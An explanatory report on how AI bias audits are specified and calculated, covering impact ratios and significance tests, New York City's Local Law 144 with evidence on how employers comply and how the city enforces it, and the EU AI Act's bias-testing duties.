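# How bias audits of AI systems are specified and whether they stay valid when models change

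## What does a bias audit measure?

A bias audit measures, by a stated procedure, how an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. The rules on such audits are most specific in hiring, where an auditor might count how often CV-scoring software recommends women and men, or Black and white applicants. Auditors can examine software that approves loans, flags benefit claims or reads medical scans in much the same way. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to make bias audits compulsory for commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers there responded. Other laws and technical standards increasingly treat bias audits as evidence that a company has met its duties.

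An audit result describes one system during one period. Companies often revise their software, and a hiring tool may run on a language model that another company trains and can replace. Anyone relying on an audit therefore needs to know exactly what the auditor measured and whether the system has changed since. Auditors can repeat a measurement after an update only if it was described precisely.

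### Who commissions an audit, and who relies on it

The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions about people. In hiring, the deployer is the employer. Most employers that use AI hiring tools lease them from a system provider, the company that puts the tool on the market. The system provider may rent a language model from a model provider, the company that trains and serves the model. It often accesses the rented model through an API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's.

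Any of these companies can commission an audit, but New York City's law requires the employer to do so, using an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. *Null Compliance* points out that this typically leaves both the employer and the auditor without direct access to the tool's inner workings and training data, which the vendor holds. The audit is published for job seekers, since it could help them decide whether to apply. Regulators and lawyers can also read it, so publishing an unflattering audit may give them evidence for a case against the employer.

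Researchers at pymetrics, which sold hiring assessments in the form of online games, published selection rates for the company's product and reported no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. The company also funded a study in which outside researchers inspected seven of its models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then analysed about 4.2 million pymetrics applications under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. Their pooled figures agreed with the company's, but they found differences large enough to prompt scrutiny when they counted job by job. At least in this case, the counting procedure explains more of the disagreement than the funding does.

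People often confuse bias audits with impact assessments and conformity assessments. In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down who a system could harm, how badly, and what it will do about it. A conformity assessment checks a system against legal requirements, such as those in the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, and covers matters like documentation and human oversight as well as bias. Both may use figures from a bias audit. Unlike a bias auditor, though, an employer could complete a thoughtful impact assessment without counting outcomes by group.

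### Counting outcomes

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. If 100 of 200 men get an interview, the men's selection rate is 0.50. Statistical parity is the condition that all groups have equal selection rates. Real groups almost never match exactly, so auditors report how far apart they are, usually as an impact ratio:

```
impact ratio of a group = selection rate of the group
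                          / selection rate of the most selected group
```

The group with the highest selection rate has an impact ratio of 1 by definition. Across all the applications Bommasani and colleagues studied, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90.

The same percentage-point gap in selection rates produces a much lower impact ratio when few applicants are selected. Selection rates of 90% and 78% give a ratio of 0.87, while rates of 20% and 8%, also 12 points apart, give a ratio of 0.40. The result also depends on comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. In the first example, the rejection rates are 10% and 22%, so members of the less selected group are more than twice as likely to be rejected.

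### Counting errors

Selection rates don't show whether the system was right. To determine that, the auditor needs to know who actually had the property the system tries to predict. Suppose 100 people apply for a job that 40 of them could do well. The system recommends 50 people, including 30 of the 40 who could do the job well.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified people / everyone | 40/100 = 40% |
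| Selection rate | recommended people / everyone | 50/100 = 50% |
| True-positive rate | qualified people recommended / all qualified people | 30/40 = 75% |
| False-positive rate | unqualified people recommended / all unqualified people | 20/60 = 33% |
| Predictive value | qualified people recommended / all people recommended | 30/50 = 60% |

An auditor calculates these measures for each group and compares them. A lower true-positive rate for women would mean the system overlooks a larger share of capable women than of capable men. A lower predictive value for women would mean its recommendations are less reliable for women. In other fields, a "positive" may harm the person it describes. The false-positive rate matters most to people on benefits whom a fraud detector wrongly flags.

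The measures are tied together:

```
selection rate = true-positive rate × base rate
                 + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)
```

In the example, the selection rate is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 0.60, or 0.50. Two groups with the same error rates but different base rates will generally have different selection rates, which is one of several ways fairness metrics conflict.

Error rates are hard to obtain in hiring. A hospital can check a flagged scan against a biopsy, but an employer seldom learns how well the people it turned away would have done the job. This is a large part of why hiring audits concentrate on selection rates, which require only the numbers of applicants and successful applicants. Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, did not test whether game play predicts job performance. Their figures can show that the system recommends fewer people from one group, but not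 how good its recommendations are.

### Changing one cue

A counterfactual test changes only a demographic cue, such as a name, and compares the system's answers. An auditor might submit a CV under the name Greg, submit the identical CV under the name Jamal, and repeat this with several hundred CVs:

```
effect of the name = average of (score with name A − score with name B)
```

Economists used this method on human recruiters, in what they call correspondence studies, long before anyone used it on software. In the largest earlier study of hiring decisions that Bommasani and colleagues found, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

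Since the two CVs are otherwise the same, a difference in their scores can't be due to qualifications, which are always a possible explanation when two groups of real applicants have different selection rates. However, the test only measures the effect of the cue. Racial disparities appeared in the outcomes of the pymetrics games even though the games contained no name or other overt sign of race to swap, so an audit using only name swaps could not have detected them. A model can produce such disparities by relying on proxies, which are variables correlated with race.

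### The four-fifths rule

Someone has to decide whether an impact ratio, such as 0.90, is too low. In hiring, the usual threshold is 0.8, which comes from the United States in the 1970s. In August 1978, four federal bodies (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice) adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They wanted a single set of principles for judging tests and other selection procedures under federal job discrimination law.

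The agencies wrote that they would generally treat a selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it was above. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Null Compliance* describes this four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb more than a rule or a law. But the rule is familiar, so employers and developers still have a strong incentive to aim for a ratio of 0.8 to stay out of trouble.

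The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made a group's applicants atypical. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or another employer's results from using the same procedure in similar circumstances.

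The agencies treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it is related to the job. This evidence can show that test scores correlate with important elements of job performance, or that the test's content represents important parts of the work. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 may therefore be lawful. The rule also compares only group totals, so a ratio of 0.85 doesn't prove that an employer treated any particular applicant fairly.

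The rule's official status is unsettled. The employment law firm Ogletree reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidance in the Guidelines, with final action projected for November. The statutory law on disparate impact (another name for adverse impact) would stay in force.

### Could the gap be chance?

The exception for small numbers calls for a way of telling a real difference from luck. The common tool is the two-sample z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues ran alongside the four-fifths rule. Write s for a group's selection rate and n for its number of applicants. The analyst first pools the two groups to get an overall selection rate p, then divides the gap between the groups by the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups really had the same rate:

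```
p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )
```

Here group 1 is the group with the higher rate, so z is positive. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If the groups' true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

Take a tool that selects 100 of 200 men and 38 of 100 women.

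```
men's selection rate    = 100/200   = 0.50
women's selection rate  = 38/100    = 0.38
impact ratio            = 0.38/0.50 = 0.76
pooled rate p           = 138/300   = 0.46
z = 0.12 / √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.97
```

The ratio is below 0.8 and z is just above 1.96, so the tool fails both tests. If both samples were half as large, the tool would select 50 of 100 men and 19 of 50 women. The selection rates and the ratio of 0.76 would stay the same, but z would fall to about 1.39 and the disparity would no longer be statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 for adverse impact, so by their standard there is none in the smaller sample. Under the looser wording of the Guidelines, a disparity like this one "may not" count as adverse impact, and the agencies can look for more data.

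The smaller sample leaves the employer too uncertain to be reassured. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from women doing about 5 percentage points better than men to women doing about 29 points worse.

A large sample can also make a small difference statistically significant. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool selects 50% of the men and 48% of the women, z is about 2.8, which is clearly significant, although the impact ratio is 0.96, close to parity. When a result is near a threshold, one or two people can change it. In the original example, one more successful woman would lower z to 1.80, and two would raise the impact ratio to exactly 0.8, which is no longer below the threshold.

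Auditors who run more tests also get more false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate for each test stays at 5%. Bommasani and colleagues examined 748 positions for adverse impact on Hispanic applicants and found it in 46 (6.1%). The share fell to 0.8% after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method that requires stronger evidence when an analyst runs many tests at once.

### What an audit specification has to settle

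Before the counting starts, somebody has to make seven choices, and most of them have more than one defensible answer.

- The groups. The Guidelines call for records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups, and leave age and disability to other laws. An auditor may also cross the categories and look at, say, Black women separately.
- The outcome. pymetrics turned each score into "recommend" or "do not recommend" at a cut-off of 0.5, but some of its clients preferred an extra "highly recommend" tier or a five-way ranking. An audit of the two-way split may say little about an employer who interviews only the top tier. The auditor must also choose between the tool alone and the whole hiring process. In usual circumstances the US agencies look at the whole process first, and at its parts only if the whole has adverse impact.
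- The data. These can be real applicants or made-up CVs, from one employer or many, for one job or all jobs together. Gaps matter as well: only 40.2% of applicants in the pymetrics data reported their race, and the rest drop out of any comparison by race.
- The metric, which could be an impact ratio, a difference in true-positive rates or predictive values, or the average effect of a changed name.
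- The threshold, if there is one. It may be 0.8 for the ratio, 1.96 for z, or both. A minimum group size belongs here too. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race.
- The auditor, including who pays, what access the vendor grants, and whether anyone can block publication.
- The date. The agencies wrote in 1978 that there are "no absolutes" in judging when a validity study has gone out of date, and that changes in the job and the labour market both bear on it. With an AI system the procedure itself can change as well, so a usable specification records the period that the data cover, the version of the tool and, where the tool runs on another company's model, the exact name under which it requests that model.

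## What does New York City's audit law require, and do employers comply?

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in New York City unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of the tool within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have been notified that the tool will assess them. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, provides most of the detail on how it works in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

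### Which tools does the law cover?

The law covers tools that use "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. The department's rule defines both phrases more precisely. The software must produce a prediction or a classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview, and a computer must have helped determine which inputs matter and how much. Software that only transcribes an interview falls outside this definition, and a points table that a recruiter wrote by hand would too.

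Whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision depends mainly on how the employer uses it. The tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's judgement. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%. The law covers the tool. If the employer instead gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, the law normally doesn't cover the same tool. *Null Compliance* points out that a job seeker could encounter one vendor's tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one of them.

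Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that decision. An auditor quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) says many decide they are exempt because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. That misreads the law, which can cover a tool that replaces nobody. But an employer can often be legitimately exempt by giving some other criterion at least as much weight as the tool's score.

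The law applies to screening at any stage, as long as the person has applied for a specific position. Employers do not need an audit to use the same software to search a bank of old CVs for people to invite to apply. The job must also be located at an office in the city at least part of the time or, if it is fully remote, be associated with an office there.

### Who may do the audit?

To count as independent under the rule, an auditor must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A vendor may commission the audit and gather the data for it, but the employer is responsible for making sure an audit took place.

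The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its rules set minimum calculations but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What does the auditor calculate?

If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and the ordinary impact ratio. Many tools produce a score instead and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. For these, the rule substitutes a scoring rate:

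```
scoring rate of a group = members scoring above the median of the whole sample
                          / all members of the group in the sample

impact ratio of a group = scoring rate of the group
                          / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group
```

For example, a tool might score 20 applicants for one job, 11 men and 9 women. Ten applicants score above the median, but the employer has time to interview only the five highest scorers.

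| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 11 | 9 |
| Score above the median | 6 | 4 |
| Scoring rate | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| Impact ratio that the rule requires | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Among the five highest scores | 4 | 1 |
| Selection rate for interviews | 36.4% | 11.1% |
| Impact ratio for interviews | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The published ratio for women would be 0.81, just above the four-fifths line, even though women are less than a third as likely as men to get an interview. With 20 people this could easily be luck, but the arithmetic is the same for 20,000. About half of any sample scores above its median, so the formula treats every scoring tool as if the employer advanced half the applicants. An auditor may add the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, but doesn't have to.

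The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The categories come from a federal workforce report. The department's examples use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, so a full audit contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 impact ratios. Ratios for the combined categories can differ a lot from those for sex or race alone. In the department's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because only 3 of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men.

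The audit categories don't include age or disability. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Lara Groves studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped to narrow the law in this way. *Null Compliance* notes that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants. A New York audit of such a system could show equal selection rates for every sex and race without revealing the age discrimination.

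### Small groups and unknown applicants

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the exclusion and still give the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. An auditor might want to exclude a small category because one selection can change its ratio substantially. In the department's example of a CV-screening tool, 17 of the 2,571 applicants were Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of them, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

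A percentage threshold is poorly suited to guarding against small numbers, though. In the culture-fit example, the sample is 168 people, so a group of 4 is 2.4% of it and the auditor has to report a ratio. In a sample of a million applicants, an auditor could drop a group of 19,000, which is enough for a reliable estimate. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of impact ratios under this exception, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

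The calculations also exclude people whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. The auditor has to state how many there are, but may not guess their demographics or use software to infer them from details such as names. This rule keeps made-up data out of the audit but leaves some very large gaps. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Several lacked it for more than half.

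To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if every unknown applicant belonged to that group:

```
lowest possible rate  = selected / (applicants + unknown)
highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)
```

In the department's CV-screening example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants had unknown demographics. If all of them were Black, the ratio could be as low as 0.51 if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 1.27 if it selected them all. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the least favourable assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assigned these applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants,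 the figure fell to 28%. This figure is probably more useful, and it is still high enough that a published ratio slightly above 0.8 means little when many applicants' demographics are unknown.

### Which data may the auditor use?

Audits use historical data by default, meaning data from real use of the tool on applicants or on employees up for promotion. The auditor can pool this data from several employers that use the same tool. The department calls any other data "test data", such as data on applicants invented by the auditor. An employer's own history with the tool determines whether it can rely on an audit that uses pooled or test data.

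| Employer's position | Audit of its own data | Audit of pooled data | Audit of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Impossible | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too little data | Not enough alone | Allowed if the employer contributes its data | Allowed |
| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if the employer contributes its data | Not allowed |

"Enough" data means enough for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department says in its answers that it has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, so the auditor decides whether there is enough. The department hasn't set standards for test data either, and asks only that the summary explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. An auditor can also limit historical data to one region or period if the audit explains why.

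Employers who pool their data don't need to have used the tool to fill similar jobs. A retailer hiring cashiers and a bank hiring analysts can rely on the same audit, even though pooling can hide a disparity at one of them. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that had posted it. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow shared data, so the overlap isn't necessarily a violation, but a job seeker may learn little about JetBlue from the audit it posted.

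About 75% of the audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't determine which the other 9% used. Test data can be much less informative than historical data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores randomly. Random scores have no connection to race or sex, so in a large sample they give impact ratios close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

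### What must the employer publish?

Before using the tool, the employer must post the results on the employment section of its website, or link to them from there. The posting has to include:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each category, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios
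- the number of people in an unknown category.

The summary has to stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. It doesn't have to state the tool's version or the jobs that the tool helped to fill. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, they couldn't tell without a version number whether a changed ratio reflected a changed tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. Employers also tended to post the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

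At least ten business days before using the tool, an employer must notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, if one is available, though the rule doesn't require employers to offer one.

### The law sets no pass mark

An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. According to the department's answers, the law doesn't require any specific action based on the audit results. The impact ratio formula is the same one federal agencies use, but the law doesn't include the four-fifths rule. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

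*Null Compliance* explains that publishing audit results is meant to push employers towards fairer software. But employers with the worst results have the most to lose by publishing them. The penalty for ignoring the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. It is unclear whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation, so the total penalty could be higher. Job seekers cannot sue under the law. Some employers could therefore reasonably decide that breaking the audit law is less risky than complying with it.

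### How many employers publish audits?

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers between October 24 and November 9, 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

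These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may also be hiding an audit, or never have heard of the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York, so the law had at least some effect there.

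The study's count could be too high or too low. The researchers drew the sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer well-known internships, and they added employers already found in a pilot search for audits, which would push the count up. The students didn't submit applications, so they missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. Later work doesn't suggest that the true number of published audits is much higher. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

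The best evidence that some employers hide bad results comes from auditors. *Null Compliance* summarises interviews by Groves and her colleagues in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Others worried that the room for interpretation would let employers cherry-pick, and had trouble getting the data they needed. Auditors would gain business from stricter rules, but they are also among the few people who see unpublished audits.

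### What do the published audits show?

In the student study, only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. The results are closer than they appear because the first study counts ratios and the second counts audits. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with all 23 ratios would contain at least one such ratio about 42% of the time. The gap between 42% and 53% is not very surprising, since ratios within an audit aren't independent and the second study covers more tools and a longer period. None of the low ratios in the second study came from comparisons by sex alone.

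Many audits also departed from the city's specification. The rule defines impact ratios so that none can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the rule requires. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, which would end the duty to audit them.

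### How well has the city enforced the law?

The Office of the New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings on December 2, 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had relied mainly on complaints and received two in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

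The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, about automated hiring tools. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Complaints would probably be rare even if the helpline worked, because applicants can't easily know that an employer used a covered tool without having it audited.

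The state's auditors also checked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company may account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. The review also left out employers that had published nothing. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had complied.

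The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve complaint handling, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It would not study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the state identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that conducted about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have a stake in how strictly the city reads such reports.

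*Null Compliance* described the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it. The department's confidence that there are few violations is therefore hard to justify.

In August 2026 the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2023 rule and answers and showed no amendment or enforcement action. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and Hoodline reported in May on a bill to create an office that would handle complaints about AI.

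Enforcement may increase under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and reports that the department has gained staff, money and a research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them.

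## What do the EU AI Act and technical standards require of a bias test?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to look for bias in high-risk AI systems and act on what they find, without specifying a bias metric or threshold. New York City, by contrast, prescribes a formula but lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the result. European standards bodies are meant to supply the technical detail missing from the Act, but their standard on bias was still a draft in late 2026.

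Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, scoring creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the system's provider. A provider can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, as candidate-scoring software generally does. A provider that makes this argument has to document it and register the system, whereas employers in New York can decide that New York's law doesn't cover their tool without telling anyone.

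### Article 10: bias in the data

Article 10 covers the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider has to:

- examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used
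- take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate.

These duties concern data more than outcomes. A provider of CV-scoring software might check how many older applicants appear in its training data and whether past recruiters marked them down. A New York auditor would instead count which applicants the software recommends. Representative data doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because the data may also reflect the recruiters' past preferences.

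Other parts of the Act deal with outputs. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and include dated, signed test reports. The Act therefore requires quantitative tests, but the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds. The same tool could pass one company's test, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and fail a competitor's, which requires the true-positive rates of men and women to be within five percentage points of each other.

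A provider that builds its product on another company's language model has a further problem, because the model provider holds most of the training data. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires a written agreement between the two companies that specifies the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The article doesn't list what the model provider must hand over for a bias test, so that will depend largely on the contract.

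### Article 15: accuracy and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for deployers. The Act doesn't set the level or the metrics. Instead, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A separate article on instructions calls for performance figures for specific groups "when appropriate". Without those figures, a single accuracy rate could hide that a tool works well for most applicants but badly for a minority.

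The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to mitigate any loops that remain. Suppose a hiring tool learns from each employer's decisions and begins by recommending slightly too few women. The employer hires fewer women, so the tool has fewer examples of successful women to learn from and recommends even fewer.

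A tool can have the same feedback loop without learning continuously. If the provider retrains it every few months on its customers' hiring decisions, its earlier outputs still influence the new training data. Article 10 also covers this case, since it requires particular attention to bias where outputs influence future inputs.

### Article 43: who checks the provider's work?

For hiring and credit systems, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself:

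1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, including on bias.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

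Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, are the only category in Annex III that a notified body can assess, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. Providers of biometric systems can still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards.

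In the Act's preamble, lawmakers explained that they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while hiring and credit systems pose a different kind of risk. The Commission can extend outside assessment later. The concern about capacity is reasonable, but the limit leaves the EU without the independent auditor that New York requires. The EU also doesn't require providers to publish their bias results, so although authorities can demand the documentation, a job seeker can't look it up.

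A provider that assesses itself carelessly could still be fined. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher figure applies to large companies. In New York, the maximum for one continuous violation is about half a million dollars a year.

### When do these duties begin?

These requirements were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation quoted above, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

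Existing systems have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the cut-off, it can keep supplying the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore remain outside the bias requirements for years. This gives providers some incentive to launch early and describe later updates as minor.

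### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Calculating selection rates by ethnicity requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally bars companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other special categories. Sex and age aren't among them, so a provider can compare men with women or younger with older applicants under the ordinary rules. It needs an exception to compare applicants by ethnicity or disability.

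The original AI Act gave one to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now use the exception to test a tool that it leases, and a model provider can use it to test a language model. In both cases the processing must be strictly necessary. Europe's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that limit, as the National Law Review reported. The company must also meet six conditions:

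- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
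- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The exception already applies, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin. It doesn't require applicants to reveal their ethnicity, or companies covered only by the extension to look for bias.

Two of the conditions could make audits harder. If other parties are not allowed to access the data, an outside auditor may have to send its code to the provider and get back only totals. And if the provider deletes the data after correcting a bias, nobody can use the same people's records to test the next version of the system. The EU has accepted some limits on auditing to protect applicants from misuse of very personal information.

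### How a harmonised standard gives legal protection

Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" leave a provider unsure how much testing is enough. In EU product law, companies usually get the answer from a harmonised standard. The European Commission described how this works in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, first in 2023 and again, with amendments, in 2025.
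2. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend and comment but don't vote or draft.
3. The public can comment on the draft during an enquiry, and the national bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fifth step, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but few are likely to give up this presumption if they can afford to follow the standard.

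The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act. A rejected applicant can still sue under the EU's equality laws, which prohibit practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify them. Those laws set no general percentage that counts as a disadvantage. A provider might therefore follow a bias standard fully and still sell an employer a tool that discriminates unlawfully.

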